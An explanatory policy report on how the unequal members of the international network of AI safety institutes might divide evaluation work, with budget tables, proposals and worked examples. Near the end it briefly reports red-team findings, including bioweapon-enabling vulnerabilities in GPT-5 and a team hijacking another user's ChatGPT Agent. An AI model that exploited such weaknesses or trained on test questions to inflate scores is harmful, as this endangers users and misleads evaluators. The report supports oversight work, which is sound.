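# Specialization and Division of Labor Among Unequal AI Safety Institutes

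## Which institutes form the network, and how unequal are they?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

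The Network's ten members are very unequal. The British institute has tens of millions of pounds a year and tests some of the most capable models before their developers release them. By one count, three of the other founding members had no institute a month before the Network's launch. Several think tanks have therefore suggested that the smaller members stop trying to match the largest and each concentrate on something different, such as a group of languages, the risks in one industry, technical standards or research funding. A member that did so would save a lot of work, but it would have to rely on tests that others ran, sometimes on models it had no chance to examine.

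### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three do technical work inside government, have a mandate tied to the safety of advanced AI, and lack regulatory powers. Such institutes can tell a developer or a minister that a model is dangerous, but they cannot fine the developer or block the release. The paper sorts their work into research, standards (guidelines and protocols for industry and government) and cooperation (connecting governments, companies and the public), with evaluations central to all three.

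An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes four common kinds. Testers can run a model through sets of tasks automatically. They can try to provoke it into harmful output (red-teaming). They can measure how much more a person, including one with bad intentions, can do with the model than without it. Or they can test AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

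In one such test, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how soon after a hacking ability appears in a closed model people will be able to use it without a company's access controls.

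Any institute with enough computing power and skill could have tested the open models in that comparison. A closed model is available only on its developer's terms, and before release only to testers the developer has admitted. Permission to test a model before release is called pre-deployment access, and an institute cannot get it through funding alone.

### How the Network arose

Governments agreed on the idea of the Network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where they released a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco and launched it: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had also joined the Seoul agreement, according to the think tank CFG's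 *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, but neither became a member in its own right.

In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- **Research:** advancing work on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices, possibly through joint testing exercises (which members have since held) and by sharing the results of domestic evaluations.
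- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

All four contain the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members agreed to a direction of work, and each kept the right to decide how far to go.

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego that the US institute hosted. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology explained the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* as a refocusing on the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, a role the department described as helping to shape the members' work on measurement.

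Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes its guidance for third-party evaluators on defining a test's purpose, making results comparable, eliciting a model's best performance, and keeping usable logs. Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose. The French institute wrote about evaluating with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. It advised evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with lightweight tests and go deeper only where these find a signal.

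The network's member list was the same in July 2026 as in November 2024. The most likely addition is Germany, which formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*).

### Money, staff, powers and access

Older comparisons of the institutes use figures from 2024, when Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for the UK, $10 million for the US and C$50 million for Canada. The UK figure is well out of date. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million and mentions £240 million that the government gave it in 2025. The two amounts are consistent if the £240 million covers three or four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious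 plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists the same sum among the final Budget measures. Neither document gives the number of years it covers, so the annual increase is unclear.

The US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Another $10 million, lent by a federal technology fund and split across two years, brings this to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Published comparisons with the British institute differ because only some count the loan. Transformer includes it and puts British funding at almost six times the American. An Associated Press story, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*,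 leaves it out and puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year.

The table gives the most recent of these figures for the UK and the US. Figures for the other five members are from 2022 and 2024 and may have changed since. A dash means the information is missing, not that the figure is zero.

| Member | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers | Pre-deployment access |
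|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | More than three times the US staff (2026) | None to compel access | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| United States | $10 million in fiscal 2026; about $15 million with the loan | Around a dozen in 2024; under a third of the UK staff in 2026 | None | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | – | Enforces the EU AI Act | – |
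| Canada | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | – | None (2024) | – |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up (2022) | – | None (2024) | – |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | – | None (2024) | – |
| France | Unclear in 2024 | – | None (2024) | – |

Australia, Kenya and South Korea are absent because Araujo and colleagues, writing a month before the San Francisco meeting, counted only seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body. The mission statement allows for members without an institute because it includes "government mandated offices".

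The UK leads the other institutes in the table only in funding. Canada's allocation averages C$10 million a year, so the US institute's budget is much closer to Canada's than to Britain's, although American companies build most of the models that everybody wants to test. The UK has no major developer of its own and no law it can use to require access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. It still gets access to new models. In October 2026, the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). His confirmation followed reports that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from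 British testers.

CFG found in 2024 that the EU's AI Office was the only body in the group with regulatory powers, since it enforces the EU's AI Act. But the office lacked expertise. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. CFG doubted that a regulator could do an institute's work, and suggested leaving risk assessment to a new institution. The office was still hiring at the time, so that doubt may no longer be justified.

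There is some evidence that the British money produces results. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to the American one. This is a rough measure, because the developers decide what goes into those documents. It is also little evidence of the quality of the American staff, which Transformer calls some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and by November the institute had no permanent leader. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The institute has also changed its name twice, from AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards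 and Innovation (CAISI), and then to Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Parity or specialization

A member in a weak position can aim for parity, the ability to do the full range of work that the largest institutes do. The British budget gives a rough idea of the cost, and an American estimate is similar. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the US institute into law at $20 million a year, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". Judging by its 2024 allocation, Canada would have to spend roughly ten times as much to reach that level. It would also have to hire experts who can test these models, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said at the same hearing that they easily earn more in the private sector. If all ten members pursued parity, they would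 bid against the companies and one another for the same specialists.

The alternative is specialization, in which members concentrate on different work and use one another's results. A member's niche is the language, sector, type of risk or function it concentrates on. In October 2026 the UK and Canada, both members, renewed a partnership that, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), combines Canadian strength in AI research with British expertise in testing. The two governments plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This is a mild form of specialization, because neither has promised to give up any work. In a strong form, a member would stop testing for biological risks, for example, because another member does it.

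Germany has made the fewest commitments of the countries facing this choice. Its government wants the new institute to analyze the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to work with partners toward common standards. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) points out that the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and its procedure for handling serious risks found by researchers were still undecided in September. Four cities were competing to host it.

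No one else can make the choice for Germany or any other member. The mission statement describes the Network as "a forum", and its members act in line with their own mandates. The document contains no voting rule, common budget or penalty. The UK coordinates the Network, but that role gives it no authority over the other nine members. The US is the largest power in the group, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses its institute, announced in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Each member therefore chooses whether to take on a niche, and can drop it when its government changes its mind.

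## Who has proposed specialization, and what would each member do?

Most proposals for dividing the Network's work date from the months between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Network's launch that November. At that point, the future members had agreed to cooperate but had not decided what to do together. The proposals come from think tanks and individual authors, so they don't commit any government. They range from a single sentence to a paragraph or two, and nearly all are hedged with "could" or "might". Only one suggests a job for each of several countries.

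Those who proposed specialization were reacting to how alike the institutes were. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), four countries and the EU soon followed Britain's example, a spread that people had begun to call the "Bletchley effect" after the site of the first AI safety summit. The resulting similarity shows in the members' public statements, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed for *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). CSIS found nine functions, from technical research and testing to investigating breaches of domestic rules, and most members planned to concentrate on the same seven. CSIS considered this overlap a strong basis for cooperation, but Araujo and colleagues, writing in the same month, worried that it could become wasteful.

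### A job for each country

Araujo and colleagues observe that each institute mostly runs general evaluations that have little to do with its own country. A model that can help an amateur write malicious software in Ottawa can also do so in Tokyo, so a second government that runs the same test will often learn what the first already knew. Araujo and colleagues concede that the science of evaluation is a formidable challenge. They still think it plausible that each additional institute would add less than the one before, and they ask what the newcomers should do instead.

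It suggests, as "a potential response", that an institute should take up the part of AI safety that best fits its country's interests and expertise. Japan and the Netherlands matter to the semiconductor supply chain, so they could specialize in compute governance, which uses AI chips and data centers to control who can train advanced models. The UK and Canada have access to AI experts and could advance research. The EU and Brazil are more willing to regulate and could keep setting limits on industry.

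This list suits countries better than institutes. The Japanese institute has no regulatory powers, so it could not restrict chip exports. It could at most study the supply chain and advise the ministries that control it. Brazil does not belong to the Network, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. The list has no suggestion for six of the ten members, including the US. It also leaves open who would continue the general evaluations once others had moved to different work.

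Araujo and colleagues also have doubts about specialization. They ask how an institute that only does research and one that sits inside a regulator would share information about a model's capabilities. A company that tells a research institute about a weakness in its model may not want a regulator to hear of it, so this difficulty directly affects the split they suggest between British research and European regulation. They also ask how countries that have taken competitive measures against each other would divide the work smoothly, and they point out that overlap can be useful as an extra line of defense.

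The paper comes closest to describing specialization by sector in a passage about India. A second wave of institutes, more interested in innovation and the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries, and the people discussing the subject in India were thinking mainly about health, education and agriculture. Araujo and colleagues are guessing at what new institutes would want to do, and they do not suggest that India test medical AI for everyone. In general, they would leave AI's effects on particular industries to the government agencies that already oversee them.

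CFG also proposed dividing the work, but only within the EU. The AI Office would handle only enforcement, while a new European institution would assess risks. This institution might be a "CERN for AI", with a scientific mission like the physics laboratory's. Araujo and colleagues also assign regulation to the EU, but they leave open who would supply it with test results. Under CFG's proposal, the EU would not have to depend on British or American tests, but it would cost more because Europe would have to pay for both enforcement and risk assessment.

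### Regions, themes and functions

One of the earliest suggestions, and the vaguest, is in *AI Safety Institutes*, a post published on the OECD's AI policy site in the months after the Seoul summit. In one sentence, it says that nations might in future divide the labor by geography or theme, which would streamline evaluations and let institutes specialize in particular areas of testing.

Division by geography could mean two things. An institute might test how models behave in the languages and conditions of its own region, producing results that no other member has. Or it might run ordinary evaluations for neighbors that have no institute. In the second case, its tests would be the same as everyone else's, and only the governments receiving the results would differ.

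The post also raises the concern that many countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems. It suggests lending these countries experts and sharing technical tools with them, rather than dividing the labor. This would bring the weaker institutes closer to the stronger ones in capability.

The Future Society, an AI policy organization, was more specific about functions. It published a report called *Weaving a Safety Net* before the San Francisco meeting and summarized it in a post, *Safer together* (dated 18 November 2024 in the OECD.AI author profile *Frank Ryan*). The post suggests that some institutes might focus on incident response and others on technical evaluations. Incident response here means handling AI failures and breaches after they happen, through agreed ways to share data, evaluate systems jointly and communicate in an emergency. Each institute could pick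 an area where it excels or one that particularly concerns it.

According to the post, specialization would let each institute use the others' work and would reduce competition for the same scarce specialists. Less competition would address the hiring problem that ten institutes would face if they all pursued parity. But *Safer together* calls it beneficial for every institute to contribute broadly, makes specialization depend on "robust knowledge-sharing", and warns that relying too much on partners could do harm.

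Pre-release evaluation and incident response need different resources. An evaluator needs access to models before deployment, which most members probably lack. An incident team needs prompt reports from companies and users, and technical staff who can work out what went wrong. It could do much of its work with models already on the market. A member that developers will not accept as a tester could therefore realistically specialize in incident response, as long as someone reports the incidents to it.

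*Safer together* names no country for either job. The Future Society has since continued to work on incidents, and its *International AI Governance* page includes *An Opportunity for Canada to Lead in AI Emergency Preparedness*. Of the organization's work, this piece comes closest to matching a country with the incident role, but it starts from Canada's own emergency management system rather than the Network.

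The 2024 post lists mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another institute's evaluation without repeating it, as a separate benefit of the Network. In practice, the strong form of specialization would require something like it, because an institute that gives up technical evaluation to work on incidents has to accept someone else's test results or do without them.

### Working groups instead of permanent niches

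*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, November 2024) shares two authors with the country list but takes a looser approach. It assigns no country a specialty. It proposes working groups, each made up of some of the members, because ten members with different priorities and skills might otherwise settle for the little they could all agree on.

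Standing groups would work indefinitely on the Network's priorities, such as monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. Project groups would work for a fixed time on a specific product, such as one kind of evaluation or a set of best practices for reducing one risk. A joint fund could pay for the participation of members that cannot afford it.

Ideally, expertise and comparative advantage would determine who joins which group. A member has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work than anyone else by doing the task, even if another member could do it faster. Adan and colleagues also want to leave room for participants that hope to develop their expertise, even though others have more to offer.

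A member can leave a working group more easily than a niche. It might spend a year on biological risks and then move to another topic. But a working group also saves less, because no government would close its own biology team to rely on a group that will dissolve in a year.

Adan and colleagues also accept a division of work based on members' alliances and how far companies trust them, rather than on members' preferences. They advise against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, because the information is highly sensitive and the companies would probably rather deal with individual governments. They think the methods for testing national-security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Those institutes would share some of their results so that other members could be well informed without access of their own. Even a country with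 excellent biologists could therefore have to rely on other members' results.

### More work for the strongest institutes

CSIS considered whether members would specialize or share equal responsibilities, and concluded that assigning specific responsibilities in 2024 would be premature because most institutes were only months old and some did not exist. Equal responsibility was the default, and CSIS saw some good in it because it encourages every member to take part and be accountable. But if each member took charge of a different project, the Network might lose time and focus, and some institutes would have to lead before they were ready.

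CSIS suggested that the Network consider using each member's comparative advantages in expertise, capacity and funding. For the time being, the US, UK and Singapore institutes could carry greater responsibilities, while members such as Kenya or Australia contributed "through more specialized ways". These roles could change as institutes matured. CSIS did not say what Kenya or Australia would specialize in.

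CSIS uses "comparative advantage" more loosely than economists do. It wants those "most able to contribute" to do so, and an institute with more money and staff is more able to contribute to almost anything, so the British institute would lead nearly every project. Under the economic definition, even the weakest member has something worth doing, because the strongest cannot do everything at once. A given evaluation could therefore go to one country under CSIS's rule and to another under the economic one.

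The institutes' youth is a weaker reason for waiting to specialize now than it was in 2024. Most of them have had two years to develop, and members have completed a joint best-practice document. Their relative budgets have also changed. CSIS found in 2024 that most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million, while the British one had about £50 million. It also reported a request for another $47.7 million for the American institute and related work on AI. Since then the British budget has grown, while the regular American budget has stayed flat. If capacity decides who does the most, the UK now has a stronger claim to the largest role than it did in 2024, and the US has a weaker one.

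CSIS also warned that collaboration takes staff time and possibly money, and recommended that the Network begin with a few projects it could finish. Members should first publish a research agenda and later develop a common approach to testing, so that they mean the same thing by "red teaming". They might also list the specific risks they would test for. CSIS proposed this list mainly to set an agenda and to show outsiders what the Network does, but it would also be a natural starting point for dividing the work by risk.

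Companies would also benefit from less duplication. CSIS says that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive. Microsoft supported the CSIS report and, as a developer, has an interest in fewer separate tests, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Regional networks and middle powers

More recent texts pay more attention to countries that have little influence over AI development. After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, proposed a "federated" network of institutes. It would be modeled on the internet, where independent organizations cooperate through common technical standards without a single authority in charge. Regional networks would build expertise in local conditions and contribute it to shared international baselines. The proposal uses Africa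 as its example, where the Smart Africa AI Council already promotes regional cooperation.

The Atlantic Council is concerned that a handful of countries design the tests, and that these do not always capture how a model performs in other societies and in underrepresented languages. This differs from the problem in the 2024 texts, where Araujo and colleagues feared that too many institutes would do the same tests. Having more institutes run the existing tests would not help here. A regional institute would have to write new ones and share the results with developers and the larger institutes, which is why the proposal emphasizes that knowledge should flow in both directions.

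The Atlantic Council also recommends continuously mapping which countries and organizations can perform which governance functions. Any serious division of labor would need such a map. But the proposal does not assign languages or risks to particular countries. The Council doubts that individual countries are the right unit, arguing that strengthening a region may be more valuable than setting up isolated national institutes. The proposal also does not give a budget for the regional networks or explain how they would get access to models.

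Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) looks at middle powers, countries with some international weight but far less than the US or China. Twenty of them and the EU had just called for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led the statement. Three Network members (Australia, Canada and Singapore) signed it along with the EU, but the UK did not. Chatham House wants Britain to help these countries coordinate while "carving out a leading role on AI security". This proposes a specialty for only one country, and a broad one. The other countries would still have to decide whether to do less security work or continue it with Britain in the lead.

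Other authors call for cooperation without proposing specialized roles for members. LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, another Atlantic Council piece, recommended that the Network keep to technical work such as evaluation methods and red-teaming, and stay out of contentious policy debates. He also wanted it to reach researchers in Latin America and Africa, give technical resources to policymakers there, and admit more members, but he did not say how members should divide the work. The summary of a 2024 workshop in the Oxford Martin School's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* likewise lists many functions an institute could fulfil, and mentions regional institutes as a possibility, without assigning functions to particular institutes.

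### The ways to divide the work

The proposals use several different bases for dividing the work, and each one would leave a member with a different kind of job:

- **Language or region:** members run similar tests on different material, such as prompts in Swahili or Korean. Each result is new, and anyone with access to the model can start.
- **Type of risk:** each member studies one danger in depth, for example cyberattacks or biological weapons. The most sensitive risks also require secret information and early access to models.
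- **Sector:** a member studies AI in one industry, such as health care, and works with the agencies that oversee it.
- **Function:** one member evaluates models while another does research, writes standards, regulates or responds to incidents. Each then needs the others' output in order to do its own job.
- **Place in the supply chain:** a member works on the part of AI production that its country hosts. The Network cannot reassign this niche, because it depends on where the factories are.

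CSIS divides the work by capacity, which applies across all five. This sets the size of each member's share before anyone decides which tasks the member will do.

The table compares the proposals on this point and on who would choose. A dash means that the text proposes no division.

| Proposal | Basis of division | What members would do | Who would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Institutes* | Region or theme | Specialize in areas of testing | National governments |
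| Araujo and colleagues | Supply chain and function | Compute governance, research or regulation | Not stated |
| CFG | Function, within the EU | AI Office enforces; a new body assesses risks | The EU |
| *Safer together* | Function or theme | Incident response or technical evaluation | Apparently each institute |
| Adan and colleagues | Topic or project | Join working groups | Not stated; skills would guide the choice |
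| CSIS | Capacity | Strong institutes do more; others make specialized contributions | The Network's members |
| Atlantic Council | Region | Build local expertise on shared baselines | Apparently regional networks |
| Chatham House | Type of risk, for the UK | UK leads on AI security | The UK |
| LaRivee | – | Cooperate on technical safety | – |

The most common suggestion is to divide work by function. This is also one of the hardest divisions to carry out, because an institute that drops a whole function has to rely on another country for it. Nobody in this group assigns a language or an industry to a particular country, although those niches are the easiest to picture for a small institute.

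Most entries in the column on who would choose are guesses based on reading the proposals. Araujo and colleagues name countries without saying who would ask them to specialize. *Safer together* proposes a central coordinating body that could align research agendas, but does not give it the power to assign roles. If each government chooses for itself, several may choose the same attractive subject and leave another uncovered.

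### The case for broad competence

Several of these authors, including some who suggest specialization, want institutes to remain competent across a wide range of work, but none argues that all ten members should match the British institute.

CSIS makes the strongest argument for governments having in-house capacity in research, testing and guidance. It says they need all three because AI develops so fast and so many scientific questions are open. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute at the time, told CSIS that the three functions reinforce one another. For instance, an institute that studies how models fail can design better tests, and the results show what its guidance to companies should cover. A government that only wrote guidance would have to rely on other people's findings.

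This is in tension with the specialized contributions that the same report suggests for Kenya and Australia. The two are compatible if a member keeps a small team in each function and leads in only one. That would save less than the strong form of specialization, and even three small teams may be too many for an office with a handful of staff.

Adan and colleagues similarly expect the better-established members to take part in all of the Network's activities, while countries whose work on AI safety has barely begun would contribute through working groups. The largest institutes would stay generalists, and mainly the others would specialize.

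CFG gives a different reason not to divide the work too neatly. It thought each country's wish to shape AI governance in its own way had produced "positive competitive dynamics", with governments setting up institutes in quick succession. Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. CFG says this evidence is anecdotal, but if CFG is right, a member that was the only one working on a subject would be under less pressure to do it well.

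The savings from specialization are just as uncertain. CSIS expects coordinated roles to save time, capacity and money, and *Safer together* predicts less competition for talent, but neither estimates how large these benefits would be.

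## When does dividing the work save effort, and when is duplicate testing useful?

When two institutes divide their work, they can save effort by not running the same test twice and by each taking on the tasks in which it has a comparative advantage.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that Institute A is large and experienced and Institute B is small. A team-week is one team working for one week. A needs 2 team-weeks to test a model's hacking skills and 4 to test its behavior in Swahili. B needs 12 and 6 for the same tests. A has 48 team-weeks available and B has 24. All these numbers are fictional.

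A is faster at both tests, but B can still help by running the Swahili tests. For each Swahili test it runs, A gives up the time for two cyber tests, while B gives up the time for only half a cyber test. B therefore has the comparative advantage in Swahili testing, and A has it in cyber testing.

| Arrangement | A completes | B completes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits its time equally | 12 cyber, 6 Swahili | 1 cyber, 2 Swahili | 13 cyber, 8 Swahili |
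| B does only Swahili and A fills the gap | 16 cyber, 4 Swahili | 4 Swahili | 16 cyber, 8 Swahili |

If B does only Swahili tests, it completes 4 in its 24 team-weeks. A spends 16 team-weeks on another 4 and has 32 left, enough for 16 cyber tests. The same staff completes three more cyber tests and just as many Swahili tests.

This gain is modest. The three extra tests take Institute A 6 team-weeks, about 8% of the institutes' combined 72. If the institutes spend more than that on meetings and explaining results to each other, they would do better to work separately.

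The gain also depends on the institutes being good at different things, not on one being bigger. If B needed 12 team-weeks for a cyber test and 24 for a Swahili test, it would take six times as long as A on both. Each institute would give up two cyber tests for every Swahili test, so they would gain nothing by specializing. A niche saves effort in this way only if the small institute is relatively good at that work, for example because its staff speak the language.

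### Where AI evaluation departs from the example

The example assumes that the institutes share their results, that users can judge the quality of those results, that the two tasks can be separated, and that skill in one does not depend on practice in the other. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI evaluation, some more than others.

Institutes do not always share what they find. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the US institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. The June 2026 halt to the institute's model assessments seems to have been partial, since the institute published on two other Chinese models in July. But in an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the institute had stopped publishing certain results.

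The quality of an institute's testing is hard to judge from outside. According to Raconteur, institutes use different assessments, and the British institute's methods follow no common standard. Small choices in how a test is run can also change the score. When the US institute, CAISI, tested an open-weight Chinese model on mathematics for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it used an answer format that the developer recommended. Without that format, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. Someone who has never run such a test would probably not think to ask about the answer format.

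Swahili and cyber testing also overlap. A model that refuses a request for malicious code in English may not refuse the same request in Swahili. Testing for this belongs to both jobs, so A and B could each assume that the other had done it.

The weakest assumption may be that B would need 12 team-weeks for a cyber test however much it practiced. B is slow partly because it runs so few. If regular practice cut the time to 3 team-weeks and B split its time equally, it would complete 4 cyber tests instead of 1. The total would then be 16 cyber and 8 Swahili tests, the same as under specialization. If B's government closed its cyber team based on the original figures, it would never find this out. But A would also get faster with practice, which favors specialization, so the overall effect of practice could favor either arrangement.

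A fifth assumption is that B could run the cyber test at all. Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the US to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The Network's other members outside the US could not have repeated that test, however many team-weeks they had.

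### What a second team adds

When B specializes, it stops running its one cyber test. If that test would have repeated one of A's, dropping it saves effort but also removes a chance to catch a mistake. Araujo and colleagues see redundancy as an extra line of defense in this sense. Their examples are institutes that overlap with other government agencies or with standards bodies, but the reasoning also applies to two institutes that test the same model.

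Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two teams each miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second team will miss 20% of the dangers that got past the first. Adding the second team then cuts the share of dangers missed from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Two teams are rarely so unconnected, since they may use the same software or public test questions. Suppose a shared flaw makes both teams miss the same 10% of dangers, and each team still misses 20% overall. The other 10 percentage points must come from the remaining 90% of dangers, so each team misses 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine, of those. If these misses are independent, both teams miss 1/9 × 1/9, or 1/81, of them. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81 ≈ 0.111, or about 11%.

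| Number of teams | All miss, if mistakes are independent | All miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Even with the shared flaw, a second team cuts the miss rate almost in half. A third team lowers it by only one more percentage point, and no number of teams can push it below 10%. Araujo and colleagues thought such diminishing returns plausible. After the second team, the money would do more good spent on finding the flaw.

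More teams also raise more false alarms. If two independent teams each wrongly flagged a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one would do so almost 10% of the time. The 20% figure may also change, because a team that expects someone else to check its work may check less carefully itself. Araujo and colleagues warn that overlap with existing organizations can diffuse responsibility.

### Repeating, replicating and extending a test

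An institute repeats a test when it runs the same tasks on the same model under the same conditions. It replicates the finding with another method when it asks the same question using different tasks. It extends the test when it asks a question the earlier evaluator left out.

Repeating a test catches errors in how someone ran it, but doesn't show whether the benchmark itself is good. NIST reported that in an early joint testing exercise, Singapore's institute raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 89.9 to 96.2 after debugging, close to the American score of 96.4.

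For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, repeating a test confirmed a result, and adding others changed the overall assessment. To check its own setup, CAISI (2026) first repeated the developer's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the reported result. It also ran eight more benchmarks, making nine across five fields, and committed to the selection in advance so that it could not pick tests that made the model look bad.

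The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, according to the developer's data, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results differed largely because the developer and CAISI chose different tests. The model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, one point less than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI had built and kept private, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One possible reason is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public test questions.

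CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on its capability minus the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 200-point lead has about three times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times in four.

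The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on hacking alone. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten runs at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both institutes also tested GLM-5.2, so there are several estimates of how far behind each of the two models was.

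| Model | Evaluator | What the evaluator tested | How far behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The developer, as CAISI read its data | Benchmarks the developer chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 months |
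| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields combined | About 6 months |

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro are compatible, because hacking is only one of CAISI's five fields. But AISI's own two tests also differ. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A government given only one of these numbers could easily misjudge how much time it had to prepare.

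The testing of GLM-5.2 is the best example of replication with another method. CAISI used 285 hacking puzzles and a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while AISI used its own short tasks. Both institutes found that the model was about as skilled at hacking as Opus 4.6, which makes it less likely that a quirk in one set of tasks produced the result. CAISI also checked the developer's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but found that the model performed significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

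### Dangers that another team found

Disagreements over benchmark scores are fairly harmless, but in several cases from 2025, an outside team found a weakness that could have hurt people. According to CEPA, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model.

Several teams tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for a user online. OpenAI's engineers knew of certain vulnerabilities but thought that existing safeguards made them useless to an attacker. A second team disproved this by combining the vulnerabilities with a known hijacking technique and taking over another user's agent in half of their attempts, CyberScoop reported.

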